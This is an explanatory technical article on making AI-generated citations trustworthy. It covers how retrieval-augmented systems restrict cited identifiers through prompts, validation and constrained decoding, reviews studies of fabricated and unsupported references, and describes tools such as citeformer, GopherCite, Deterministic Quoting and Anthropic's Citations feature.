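# Restricting AI citations to retrieved sources and exact source passages

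## What a citation in an AI answer claims, and how it can fail

A citation in an AI-generated answer is a marker, usually a bracketed number or a link, that ties a statement to a source so that a reader can check it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce citations easily, but many have referred to papers, court cases or web pages that never existed. One remedy is to have the system fetch documents first and let the model cite only those. Some systems also print the exact words of the cited passage beside the claim. A citation made this way refers to a real source, but the cited passage may still not support the statement.

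### From question to cited answer

The common design is retrieval-augmented generation, which Anthropic's *Glossary* describes as a combination of search and text generation. When a user asks a question, software searches a document collection or the web for related text and places the results next to the question in the model's input. The model then writes an answer. A model with a search tool can also run the search itself. The *retrieval set* is the documents or passages that the system fetches and gives to the model for an answer.

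Each item in that set needs a label, or *identifier*, before the model can cite it. In its guide to citation formatting for developers, OpenAI recommends short, stable identifiers such as "block1". The developer also decides how finely to divide the material. The smallest piece that a citation can single out is a *chunk*. OpenAI advises most developers to cite blocks of text, because a citation to a whole document is imprecise and line ranges are harder for the model to get right.

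The model then writes its answer one token at a time, adding each token to the text before producing the next. Tokens are short pieces of text that average about 3.5 English characters in Anthropic's Claude. In its first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word from the words before it.

The model generates citation markers in the same way as the rest of its answer. In the format that OpenAI recommends, it writes an opening symbol, the word "cite", an identifier and a closing symbol as ordinary text, and separate software later turns these strings into links. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) measured how strongly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct leaned towards citing when it had just completed a short factual answer. They subtracted the score of the full stop from the score of the opening bracket. If the bracket scores higher, the model begins a citation, and no separate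 step looks up where the preceding words came from. OpenAI's sample instructions include a rule against inventing identifiers, which implies that models can invent them.

OpenAI's web search tool returns an answer with the URL and title of each cited page and the positions in the answer where each citation applies.

### Five questions about one citation

Suppose that a user asks what a certain blood-pressure drug does, and that the search brings back three passages about a trial of it. (The example is invented. Systolic pressure is the higher of the two numbers in a blood-pressure reading, and mmHg is its unit.)

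- S1: "The drug lowered average systolic blood pressure by 4 mmHg."
- S2: "The trial did not measure strokes."
- S3: "The trial enrolled 312 adults over 60."

The model answers: "The drug prevents strokes [S1]." The interface prints the text of S1 beside the sentence. A careful reader could ask five things about this citation:

1. **Existence:** is there such a source at all?
2. **Membership:** is it in the retrieval set?
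3. **Exactness:** does the quoted text match the source word for word?
4. **Support:** does the cited text, read in context, give sufficient grounds for the claim?
5. **Provenance:** did the model get the claim from the cited text, or from memory?

S1 is in the retrieval set, and the interface has copied it exactly. The citation is therefore *valid*, which here means only that the identifier, or the passage it points to, is in the retrieval set. But the citation fails on support, because S1 is about blood pressure and, according to S2, nobody in the trial counted strokes. Readers can't tell from the printed answer whether it also fails on provenance.

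Existence and membership are separate questions because models can cite sources that their searches did not return. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten commercial systems cited in answers to research questions. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. The archive is incomplete, so a few may have been real pages that it missed. Although the systems could search the web, they wrote addresses that a search is unlikely to have returned. OpenAI's deep research agent was among the better ones at 3.5%. Rao and colleagues guess that it may restrict its links to pages it has visited, but they could not inspect the system to check.

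A model may also cite a real paper from its training data that the search never returned. The source then exists, but the model did not have its text when it wrote the answer. Membership in the retrieval set is therefore a stricter condition than existence. A system that enforces membership also ensures that every cited source exists, at least as a text the system fetched.

Models differ much more in how exactly they quote than in how often they cite a source that doesn't exist. In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) gave six models up to ten veterinary papers for each of 67 questions and asked for excerpts with a source identifier and line numbers. Identifiers that matched no source were rare, ranging from none for two of the models to 2.1% for the worst, Mistral Small 4. The share of excerpts that matched the cited lines word for word ranged from 93.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro down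 to 41.5% for Mistral Small 4. Most of the mismatches were harmless formatting differences or faithful paraphrases. Mistral Small 4 was the exception, with more than 14% of its excerpts partly or wholly made up. So a model can name the right document and still misquote it, and a reader who sees quotation marks has no reason to suspect the error.

Support is harder to define, because it depends on how much a reader may infer. Under the best-known test, from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues' *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), a passage P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would agree to the sentence "According to P, s". The statement is read in context, so "he was 25 years old" might mean that George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album was released. The reader may also do some reasoning. If the passage gives Harrison's date of birth and the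 month of the album's release, it supports the age that a reader can work out from them. Rashkin and colleagues concede that such cases become difficult when they require background knowledge, which differs from person to person.

"According to S1, the drug lowered average systolic blood pressure" passes this test, and "According to S1, the drug prevents strokes" does not. Lower blood pressure does go with fewer strokes. Adler, Agodoa and colleagues (2021), in *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease*, pooled 48 randomised trials with 344,716 participants and found that a drop of 5 mmHg in systolic pressure cut the risk of stroke by 13%. A reader who knows this can make a fair guess about strokes from S1, but that guess relies on a second source that the answer never cites. Even with that source, "prevents" is a strong word for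 a reduction of that size, averaged over many drugs. The claim may be close to the truth, but its citation is still bad. Unsupported citations are hard to catch in large part because a knowledgeable reader finds the sentence plausible, sees a real passage on the same topic, and moves on.

The remaining question is provenance, or where the model got the sentence. It may have written the sentence from memory of other texts about blood-pressure drugs and strokes, then attached the nearest passage. Or it may have read S1 and overstated what it says. The printed words would be the same either way. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives a harmless example: a model that already knows Berlin is the capital of Germany cites a retrieved document that happens to agree. The paper calls a citation *faithful* only if the document is in the retrieved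 set, supports the statement and causally influenced it. The stroke citation cannot be faithful by that definition, however the model produced the sentence, because S1 doesn't support it. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) traced between 1.2% and 15.7% of citable claims to memory, depending on the model. Support matters more than provenance to a reader who only wants to check a fact, but provenance matters when someone takes the citations as an account of how the model produced the answer.

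### Missing citations and bad sources

All five questions are about citations that are present, but an answer can also fail by leaving citations out. *Coverage* is the share of claims needing a source that have a citation. Suppose the answer about the drug continued, "The trial enrolled 312 adults over 60", without a citation marker. S3 fully supports that sentence, but the reader can't tell, and coverage falls to one claim in two.

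High citation coverage doesn't help if the citations are attached to the wrong words. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how long the character Gabby spends in a coma in the novel *The Choice*. The answer attaches five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice", which repeat the subject of the question, and none to "three months", the information the user asked for.

Coverage varies widely between models and depends on how it is counted, so a coverage figure is of little use without its counting rule. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a test of clinical answers with verbatim quotes, reports that GPT-5-mini attached a citation to every one of its 568 claims. GPT-4.1-mini did so for 47.7% of its 570 claims under the strictest rule for matching citations to claims, and 86.3% under the loosest. The strict figure dropped to 34.4% when a citation also had to contain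 a quote that passed a word-for-word check.

The source itself may also be wrong. If S1 misprinted a true reduction of 1 mmHg as 4 mmHg, an answer that repeated "4 mmHg" and cited S1 could pass all five questions and still misinform the reader. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left source quality out of their test, for other measures to assess. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, had five experts review answers from a public information service on the European Union, run by the University of Iceland, before it opened for Iceland's referendum on accession talks. The experts flagged at least one cited source in 65 of the 187 web-search answers they reviewed (35%), nearly always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. When the same system drew on the service's own archive of edited articles, they flagged far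 fewer sources, and only for being out of date, but the archive often had nothing on the question. Einarsson and colleagues conclude that tying answers to retrieved text "moves the problem rather than removing it". That seems right, and no rule about which retrieved passages a model may cite can change it, because such a rule applies only after the search has chosen the passages.

### References written from memory

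Restricting citations to retrieved sources was a response to a cruder failure, invented references. A model with no retrieval set generates a reference as it generates everything else, one likely token after another, and an invented title can be just as likely as a real one. In a 2023 study summarised in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), Walters and Wilder checked 636 references in short literature reviews written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated.

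Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive recent test, reported in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers and replaced one reference in each with a placeholder. Then they asked 26 models from eight developers, none with web search, to supply the missing reference's title, authors, journal, year and either its ID in PubMed (the main index of medical literature) or its DOI (the standard identifier for published papers). Software checked every title against PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and a person reviewed each near match.

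Topaz and colleagues counted a response as *fabricated* when its title matched no paper in any of the four indexes. If the title was real and at least one of the numbers led to the same paper, the response was *verifiable*. If the title was real but none of the numbers led to that paper, the response was a *partial match*. In one partial match, a model gave the exact title of a study on cardiovascular fat tissue with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. The remaining responses were refusals.

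| Outcome | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 13,580 | 55.4% |
| Verifiable | 7,581 | 30.9% |
| Partial match | 2,948 | 12.0% |
| Declined | 409 | 1.7% |

The 55% is an average over a mixed group of models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023 and several small models, so it doesn't represent the error rate of a good current system. Ministral 3B, a small model, fabricated references 98.4% of the time. The five models released in 2026 had a pooled rate of 35.3%, and GPT-5.5 had a rate of 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, partly because it declined 52.1% of the requests; 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. The choice of passages may also have raised the rates. In 50 of the 69 passages, the removed reference was itself a fabrication that had appeared in print, and a real paper that fits such a passage may be harder to find than usual.

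The details of real papers were not always correct. In the verifiable references, the journal and year were nearly always right, but the author list was correct in only 51.7% of those that could be checked. Typically the model got the first author right and made up the rest, as one would expect from a program that continues a text plausibly and has no record to copy from. Topaz and colleagues suggest that a retrieval system should give the model the complete record so that it doesn't have to fill in the gaps.

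Their study checked only whether the cited papers existed and whether the bibliographic details were right, so a real paper counted as verifiable even if it had nothing to do with the passage. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) checked for support in citations from three models that could search biomedical databases while they worked. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the pattern of errors is almost reversed. Of 4,863 citations, about 35, or 0.7%, were invented. Among the real ones, 15.9% led to a paper that did not support the claim according to one AI judge, and 10.6% according to another. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, report a wider gap for leading models doing web research, with more than 94% of links working but only 39% to 77% of the cited facts supported. In one of Jeong's cases, a model wrote that a Covid vaccine had kept an efficacy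 of about 91%. The figure was roughly right and the model named the correct trial, but the PubMed number beside the claim belonged to an ophthalmology paper that never mentions a vaccine.

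## How a system limits the identifiers a model can cite

The model that put an ophthalmology paper's PubMed number beside a claim about a vaccine had to write out the number itself. Most numbers in PubMed's range belong to some paper, so one wrong digit usually leads to a different paper rather than an error page. A system can instead keep the numbers, titles and web addresses in its own records, give each document it fetches a short identifier, and have the model write only that identifier.

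The model might still write an identifier that matches no passage. For example, a model given the three blood-pressure passages S1, S2 and S3 might write "[S4]". The developer can instruct the model not to write S4, check the finished answer for it, or make it impossible to generate.

### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest way to limit the identifiers a model cites is to state the limit in the prompt. OpenAI suggests telling the model not to invent identifiers, to cite only the passages supplied in the prompt, and never to cite outside authorities. Models mostly comply, and they rarely cited unknown identifiers in the veterinary test by Kartáč and colleagues.

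But an instruction is only text in the model's input. It makes "[S4]" less likely but leaves every token available to the model, and other text in the input can have the opposite effect. For example, a user may ask for a source that the search didn't return, or a retrieved page may contain many bracketed reference numbers of its own, which the model can copy.

### Checks on the finished answer

A program can compare each identifier in the answer with the retrieval set before the user sees the answer. OpenAI advises developers to validate citations at this point, but the sample code in its guide accepts any identifier made of letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, so S4 would pass even if it were not in the retrieval set. The developer has to add that comparison.

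eCourtDate, a company that makes software for courts, includes that comparison in its chatbot service. The program numbers the retrieved passages, tells the model to cite them by number, and scans the finished answer for markers. It then builds a citation for each number that matches a passage. It leaves every marker in the text, though, including any that match nothing, so an application that prints the text unchanged can show a user "Source 9" with nothing behind it. Deleting the marker would tidy the page, but the claim would stay, now without a citation.

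The program could instead reject the whole answer and ask again. *Structured outputs*, a handbook page from Modular, a company that sells software for running models, describes a loop that sends the model a description of the error and repeats until the answer passes or the program reaches a retry limit. Each retry requires another model call, and the answer may still fail after the last one.

Developers often express the rule as a schema, a machine-readable description of the form an answer must take. A schema for cited answers might require a list of claims, each with a source field whose value must be S1, S2 or S3. A developer's own validator can reject an answer that breaks the schema.

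The large providers now offer something stricter. OpenAI announced its version in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024). An earlier mode had made models better at producing valid JSON, a common format for structured data, but did not guarantee that the JSON would match the developer's schema. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Structured Outputs Deep-dive*, quotes the company's explanation that the new mode converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for the strings that may occur, and enforces it by constrained decoding. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* gives the same explanation for Claude. On these services, a strict schema prevents the model from generating S4, rather than rejecting it afterward. OpenAI says its guarantee doesn't hold if the model refuses the request or the answer stops before it is complete.

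### Masking tokens during generation

At each step, a language model computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the program draws the next token from them. Constrained decoding adds a step before softmax. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *XGrammar-2*. The software sets the logit of every forbidden token to minus infinity, so softmax gives it a probability of exactly zero.

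After masking the invalid tokens, the method described in *Constrained Decoding* (2026) renormalises the rest so that their probabilities add up to one again. If A is the set of allowed tokens and p(t) is the model's original probability for token t, the new probability of an allowed token is p(t) divided by the sum of p over A. The allowed tokens therefore divide the lost probability in proportion to their original probabilities.

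Most of a cited answer is free prose, so the software needs the mask only inside citation markers. The procedure runs as follows.

1. The software watches the text for the symbol that opens a marker, such as a square bracket. Until the symbol appears, the model writes freely.
2. Once a marker is open, the software goes through the vocabulary and lists every token that could still lead to an allowed identifier, given what the marker already contains.
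3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, rescales the rest, and draws the next token.
4. It repeats the listing and masking for each further token. When the marker contains a complete identifier, the closing symbol joins the list of allowed tokens. If no allowed identifier is longer, the closing symbol is the only token left.
5. After the closing symbol, the model returns to free prose.

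*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) calls the component that makes the list a completion engine. It takes the text so far and the vocabulary, tests each token as a continuation, and returns a string with a one or a zero for each token. Li and colleagues built the switch between free and restricted text for a model's calls to outside software, not for citations. A developer registers an opening tag and the grammar that applies after it. The engine scans ordinary text for the tag, applies the grammar when the tag appears, and lifts it at the end of the restricted text. Citation markers can be handled the same way.

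If ordinary prose may also contain square brackets, the model can write "[S4]" as prose and the mask never applies. The software therefore has to treat every opening bracket as the start of a marker, or start markers with a symbol that doesn't occur in normal writing. OpenAI's recommended format avoids this problem by starting with a Unicode character that has no standard meaning.

Speed used to be a serious obstacle because the vocabulary is large and the software must produce a new mask at every restricted step. Li and colleagues explain that their earlier engine, XGrammar, sorts most tokens into allowed and forbidden ones ahead of time and checks only the few that depend on context while the model is writing. This preparation must be repeated whenever the grammar changes, and a citation grammar changes with the retrieval set. In remarks that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced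 in 2024, OpenAI's Ted Sanders warned that the first request with each new schema would be slow for this reason. XGrammar-2 reuses the parts that different grammars share and prepares grammars more than six times faster than earlier engines. A developer can also avoid much of the delay by always retrieving, say, ten passages and numbering them 1 to 10. The schema then stays the same from one question to the next, unlike one that lists the documents' web addresses.

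Sanders also urged caution because failures under a strict schema, though rarer, are worse. The model can get stuck in a loop, printing meaningless text that still satisfies the schema.

Masking guarantees that the chosen identifier is valid, but the model still has to choose the right one. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) compared plain instructions with constrained decoding on three sets of questions. Their software tracked whether the model was writing a claim, an identifier or a quotation, and restricted identifiers and quotations to what was in the documents. They scored the cited documents against a list of correct ones, with 100 for a perfect match. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the constraint raised the score from 33.9 to 74.6 on general-knowledge questions but lowered it from 58.1 to 43.4 on biomedical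 ones. Because the constraint also covered quotations, neither change measures the effect of limiting identifiers alone. The biomedical result does show that a model can get worse at picking documents even when it can't name a nonexistent one. The strict format also made some attempts fail. When that happened, the software restarted the answer up to three times, with more randomness each time, and discarded it if no attempt succeeded.

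### Identifiers that span several tokens

A single fixed list of allowed tokens is enough when every identifier is one token, but the number 12 may take two tokens, and document titles or keys take more. Suppose the allowed identifiers are 1, 2 and 12, and each digit is a token. If the software only restricted the model to the digits 1 and 2 inside the marker, the model could still write 11, 21 or 22. The software therefore also has to take into account which digits have already appeared.

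A *prefix tree* stores this information. Each path down from the root spells out the beginning of at least one allowed identifier, and the branches at any point are the tokens that may come next. *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (2020) used such a tree to make a model name Wikipedia articles by title, at an average of six tokens per title. For 1, 2 and 12, the tree gives these rules:

| Identifier so far | Tokens allowed next | Reason |
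|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1, 2 | Every allowed identifier starts with 1 or 2 |
| 1 | 2, closing bracket | 1 is complete, but 12 is still possible |
| 2 | closing bracket | No allowed identifier continues from 2 |
| 12 | closing bracket | No allowed identifier continues from 12 |

Suppose the model has written the opening bracket and a 1, and its unmasked probabilities for what comes next are 50% for a 3, 30% for the closing bracket, 10% for a 2 and 10% for everything else. Without the mask, it would most likely cite source 13. The mask allows only the closing bracket and the 2, whose probabilities rescale to 75% and 25%. The answer will therefore cite source 1 or source 12, and readers won't be able to tell from the text that 13 was the most likely citation before masking.

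Unlike the vocabulary in this example, many real vocabularies contain 12 as a single token, and some contain a digit joined to a bracket. The engine handles these tokens by checking their characters against the tree. After the opening bracket, it allows the token 12, whose characters follow a path in the tree, but not the token 13.

The closing bracket marks where the number ends, which distinguishes source 1 from source 12. Some formats have no closing symbol and use, for example, a caret followed by a number. If the model writes "^1" and the prose continues with a 2, the reader sees "^12". A grammar for such a format has to forbid digits directly after the marker or require punctuation there.

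The tree should contain only the retrieval set for the current answer. *GRAFT* (da Silva, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a tree that covers a whole collection of 11,359 papers on language processing, because its model does the retrieving. The model finds related papers by generating identifiers, each of which is the start of a phrase about a paper's problem, method, results or contribution. Every identifier it generates belongs to a real paper, but the paper may have little to do with the query, so da Silva and colleagues drop candidates that a separate map of related papers does not connect to the query. If a system for writing cited answers used a tree that large, it could cite real papers that are not in the retrieval set.

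### Why nonexistent sources disappear

If the retrieved sources are numbered from 1 to N, the mask allows only those N identifiers. The system stores a record of each source's title, authors, date and address. After the model finishes, software looks up each number in the answer and prints the matching record, so the reference list can contain only retrieved sources. This holds regardless of the model's quality or the prompt's wording. Even a model that picked its tokens at random would cite only sources from the list, so the guarantee doesn't cover whether a source supports the claim it is cited for.

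The printing step is as important as the mask. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out that a model connected to a bibliographic database can still invent or corrupt details as it processes the search results. If the model wrote the title and authors after a valid identifier, the author list might be as unreliable as those that Topaz and colleagues checked. Web addresses written by a model can also be unreliable. Rao and colleagues collected 168,021 addresses from three models' answers to questions in 32 academic fields, and 8.2% of them did not open. A stored address can also go dead, but software that copies it from the record won't misspell it.

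The first of the argument's two assumptions is that the records are genuine. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes how Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, found what appeared to be a rewritten version of a preprint by O'Brien and two colleagues, published under the names of six authors who did not exist. A system that fetched the fake article would store those names and print them unchanged. A record can also remain in the system after its source has gone offline. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) found that between 2.1% and 15.5% of citations from search-equipped models, depending on the model, led to pages that were no longer accessible. In one case, a model cited the Fifth National Climate Assessment at a US government address that had gone offline months before.

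The argument also assumes that each identifier leads to the right record, but identifiers may not be unique. In the collection that da Silva and colleagues use, two papers occasionally share one, and the software returns both. That is harmless in a list of search results, but in a citation it would leave the reader unsure which paper the model was citing.

### A worked case: citeformer

citeformer is an open-source Python library that Blaise Albis-Burdige first released in April 2026. The idea came from jsonformer, an older library that constrains a model's tokens so that its output fits a JSON schema. For each answer, citeformer counts the sources and builds a grammar around one rule:

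`cite-id ::= "[" ("1" | "2" | ... | "N") "]"`

A citation is an opening square bracket, a number from 1 to N, and a closing bracket. The example in citeformer's *Getting started* supplies three sources, Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and two papers on language models, so the grammar does not allow a citation to source 4. The library forbids the opening bracket everywhere else in the text. This rules out Markdown links, which also use square brackets, so the library offers round brackets, curly brackets and a caret as alternatives. The model does not write the reference list, which a separate part of the library formats from stored records in any of six academic styles.

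The developer using the library also chooses where the model may or must cite. Under one policy, citations are optional and can appear anywhere. Another policy requires a citation after each quotation, and the strictest requires one at the end of every sentence.

Albis-Burdige recounts in citeformer's *ADR-007* (2026) that Qwen 2.5 0.5B Instruct, a very small model, initially wrote 200 tokens of prose under the strictest policy without a single citation. The mask was working correctly, but the grammar specified only how a sentence had to end, not when, and the model ran out of tokens before ending one. The fix, in citeformer's *ADR-009* (2026), limits the prose in a sentence to 240 characters. Once the model reaches that limit, the only token it can write is the one that opens a citation, even in the middle of a clause. Coverage then looks perfect, but some citations appear where they do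 only because the model reached the character limit. The published grammar also bans full stops inside a sentence, so a model under the strictest policy cannot write "4.2 mmHg".

citeformer's *Guarantees* describes three tiers of enforcement, which depend on where the model runs. For a model on the developer's own machine, the library masks the tokens itself. For hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral, it sends a strict schema and relies on the provider to reject anything that breaks it. For Claude, it uses Anthropic's own citation feature, and Anthropic guarantees that these citations contain valid pointers to the supplied documents. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, warns that a request combining this feature with a strict schema returns an error.

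Albis-Burdige has since revised this account. According to citeformer's *Architecture*, the providers' strict modes now mask tokens as well, so the tiers differ mainly in whose computer does the masking. The page dates the change to late 2025, although OpenAI said in August 2024 that its own mode masked tokens. Where the masking happens still matters to anyone verifying the guarantee, because a customer of a hosted service can't inspect the mask. It also matters for services that pass requests on to other companies, such as OpenRouter, where citeformer by default refuses any company that would ignore the strict mode.

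Albis-Burdige tested the library with a prompt that demanded citations to sources 7 and 8 when the model had only six. citeformer reports a fabrication rate of 100% without the grammar and 0% with it. A broader sweep of 40 runs, covering four prompts, two models and five random seeds, produced no markers outside the list. These are the developer's own small tests, and a table in the citeformer project description gives the sweep as 24 runs rather than 40.

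The case for zero failures rests on the grammar, and the 40 clean runs are better understood as a search for bugs in the code that applies it. As a sample, they would be weak evidence, because a library that failed in 7% of runs would still complete 40 without a failure about one time in twenty. The search has gone further for OpenAI and Anthropic, where the library's tests contact the live services, than for Gemini and Mistral, where they use a simulated connection.

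None of these tests covers how a developer's own application maps numbers to records. In citeformer, a source's number is its position in the list, so if a developer puts the sources in the prompt in one order and passes them to the library in another, the markers will be valid but lead to the wrong documents.

Author-date styles add a further risk because the model's citations are only numbers, which must be replaced with names and years, such as "(Smith, 2023)". citeformer's *ADR-002* (2026) leaves this to the developer and offers a few lines of sample code, which pair the first citation with the first reference, the second with the second, and so on. If an answer cites source 1 twice and the reference list includes each source once, the second citation of source 1 will get the name and year of another source. Albis-Burdige is aware of the general danger, and describes stripping out markers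 and reinserting them after generation as "an unchecked mutation" in citeformer's *ADR-011* (2026), which introduced the alternative brackets.

### What the model can still write in prose

The mask restricts only the text inside the marker, so the model can write anything in the sentence around it. Even if passage S1 doesn't include a university, year or number of patients, a model could write, "A 2019 Stanford trial of 4,000 patients showed that the drug prevents strokes [S1]." This sentence satisfies the grammar because its only marker points to a stored passage, but a reader may well assume that the university, year and number of patients came from the source.

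The model can even write a complete reference this way. If square brackets mark citations, it can still put "(Marsh and Oduya, 2019)" in the middle of a sentence, although no such paper exists. This looks like a citation to the reader, but the software treats it as ordinary text and prints no record for it. The prompt can forbid outside authorities, as OpenAI recommends, but the model may not follow that instruction. Masking can't easily enforce the rule, because it needs a list of what the model may write next, and nobody can list every acceptable sentence in advance. A program could search the finished answer for names and numbers that occur in none of the retrieved passages. It would flag the Stanford trial, but also many acceptable sentences that round a figure or expand an abbreviation. citeformer checks whether sources support the claims in a separate, optional step.

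Retrieved text can also contain invented references. *GhostCite* (2026) found invalid references in published papers from every conference it studied, affecting 1.08% of AI conference papers and 1.01% of security conference papers. Most of the affected papers had only one, and some of these are probably human errors. The journalists Naddaf and Quill report that Google Scholar alerted Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, to a citation in the *International Dental Journal*. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint.

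Suppose a search returns the dental paper, and the model writes that Cabanac published this work in *Nature*, with a marker for the dental paper. The identifier is valid, the dental paper exists, and it lists the *Nature* article among its references. The claim has support under the "According to P" test, although the *Nature* article was never published.

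## How citation interfaces return the exact source text

A model can cite a valid identifier and still misquote the source, as Mistral Small 4 often did in the veterinary test by Kartáč and colleagues. To prevent this, some citation interfaces have the model write a pointer, such as a sentence number, instead of the quotation. Ordinary software then copies the text at that location from the stored document, so the quotation matches the stored text exactly.

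The other, earlier way to get exact quotations is to let the model write them while software masks every token that would depart from the source. With both methods, the model still chooses the passage, and neither method checks whether it supports the claim.

### GopherCite

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind that backs each answer with one quotation. Software sends the user's question to Google Search and puts text from the results into the model's input. The model then writes its claim, the title of a document and a quotation from that document, with special symbols marking the start and end of each part.

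After a short round of training, the model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time. To prevent the remaining errors, Menick and colleagues added a mask like the one that limits identifiers, but based it on the text of the documents instead of a list of labels. The model may write anything in a claim, but it may only write the title of a document in its input as a title, and each token in a quotation must continue a passage that occurs in those documents.

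The three passages about the blood-pressure drug show the effect, if each word counts as one token. A quotation that begins with "The" can continue with "drug" (from S1) or "trial" (from S2 and S3). After "The trial", the next word must be "did" or "enrolled", and after "The trial did" it must be "not", unless the quotation ends there. So the model can't turn S2 into "The trial did measure strokes". But it can start the quotation later in S2 and quote only "measure strokes", which also matches the source exactly.

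The mask was a prototype and let some faults through, so in a later stage of training Menick and colleagues also penalised the model for altered quotations and wrong titles. Human raters then judged an answer *plausible* if it was a reasonable reply, and *supported* if the quotation alone was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The best versions of GopherCite gave answers that were both plausible and supported for 80% of 115 short factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that called for an explanation.

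The comparison answers show most clearly that quoting a source exactly does little to ensure that the quotation supports the answer. For the factual questions, Menick and colleagues paired each known correct answer with real text from the right Wikipedia article, changing only which passage they used. When the text was a passage that a person had picked as evidence, 83.5% of the pairs passed both tests. The rate fell to 51.3% for the sentence whose wording was closest to the question and answer, 19.1% for the article's first sentence, and 3.5% for a random sentence.

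Masking did not make the original Gopher model good at choosing quotations. When Menick and colleagues showed it some examples, with no further training, and let it write quotations under the mask, 20.7% of its explanations passed. When a crude word-matching program instead picked the sentences most similar to Gopher's answer, 42.1% passed. The program had an advantage because it also chose among eight attempts, but it was at least competitive with the model's own exact quotations.

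When a user asked on what day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", GopherCite gave a precise date in March 1977, but the lines it quoted mention the pubs and not the date. The raters found the answer plausible but unsupported. GopherCite could avoid some of these failures by declining to answer when a second model, trained on human ratings, gave its best attempt a low score. With the threshold set so that it attempted 70% of the questions, raters found more than 90% of its factual answers and more than 80% of its explanations both plausible and supported.

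Other weaknesses come from the format. The model writes the claim before the quotation, so the quotation may not be where the claim came from, and Menick and colleagues say they don't try to guarantee that it is. A single quotation also can't establish a claim such as "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which would require a list of every president's occupation. Raters sometimes took a quotation too literally. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan, and the raters marked the answer as supported.

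### Deterministic Quoting

In April 2024 Matt Yeung of Invetech, a company that designs medical devices, described a method called Deterministic Quoting, which needs no mask. The developer divides the documents into chunks and puts a unique reference string at the start of each chunk in the model's input. The developer also prompts the model to quote whole sections and begin each quotation with its string. Software then discards the model's quoted words and uses the string to fetch the original text from a database. If no chunk has that string, the quotation is invalid.

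The reader sees the fetched text in a blue box and the model's own prose on a white background, and only the blue text is guaranteed to match the source exactly. The procedure is roundabout because the model writes out a passage that nobody will read, but it works with a hosted model whose token scores the developer can't change. GopherCite's mask requires control over how the model picks each token.

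The strings need careful choosing because several documents may contain a "Section 1: Introduction", and a collection may hold several revisions of the same document. If two revisions share a string, the lookup can return an exact quotation from the wrong revision.

Yeung reports a preliminary test on 60 cases from private data, comparing an ordinary retrieval system built on ChatGPT with the same system after the change. The changed system altered none of the boxed text. Errors in the surrounding prose fell from 12% to 2%, and the share of answers with a relevant quotation or relevant data rose from 90% to 92%, a difference of one answer. Yeung had not expected relevance to improve and only wanted to be sure that it didn't get worse. About five of the 60 answers still put irrelevant material in the box reserved for exact source text.

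### One request to Anthropic's Citations feature

Anthropic built the same idea into its API, the interface through which other companies' programs use Claude. *Anthropic's new Citations API* (Willison, 2025) compares the feature to Deterministic Quoting, a good idea that takes a lot of prompt-writing and code to build. With Citations, the developer still has to find the relevant documents, but Anthropic's software does the rest.

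The feature's documentation, Anthropic's *Citations*, gives a small example. A developer asks what colour the grass and the sky are, and sends a document called "My Document" that contains two sentences, "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The request then goes through four steps.

1. Software splits the document into chunks. Plain text and the text of PDFs become sentences. A developer who wants larger or smaller pieces can send ready-made blocks, which the software leaves as they are.
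2. Claude receives the chunks and the question. It also sees the title and any notes that the developer has put in a "context" field, but it can't cite either of them.
3. Claude writes its answer and puts its citations in an internal format. It can cite one sentence or a run of several.
4. Software reads these citations, copies the cited text out of the document, and returns the answer as a series of text blocks. Each block can carry a list of citations.

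One block might contain the words "the grass is green". Its citation has six fields.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | `char_location` | The location is a range of characters |
| `cited_text` | "The grass is green. " | The words that the software copied |
| `document_index` | 0 | The first document in the request |
| `document_title` | My Document | The title that the developer supplied |
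| `start_char_index` | 0 | The position where the cited span starts |
| `end_char_index` | 20 | The position just after the cited span |

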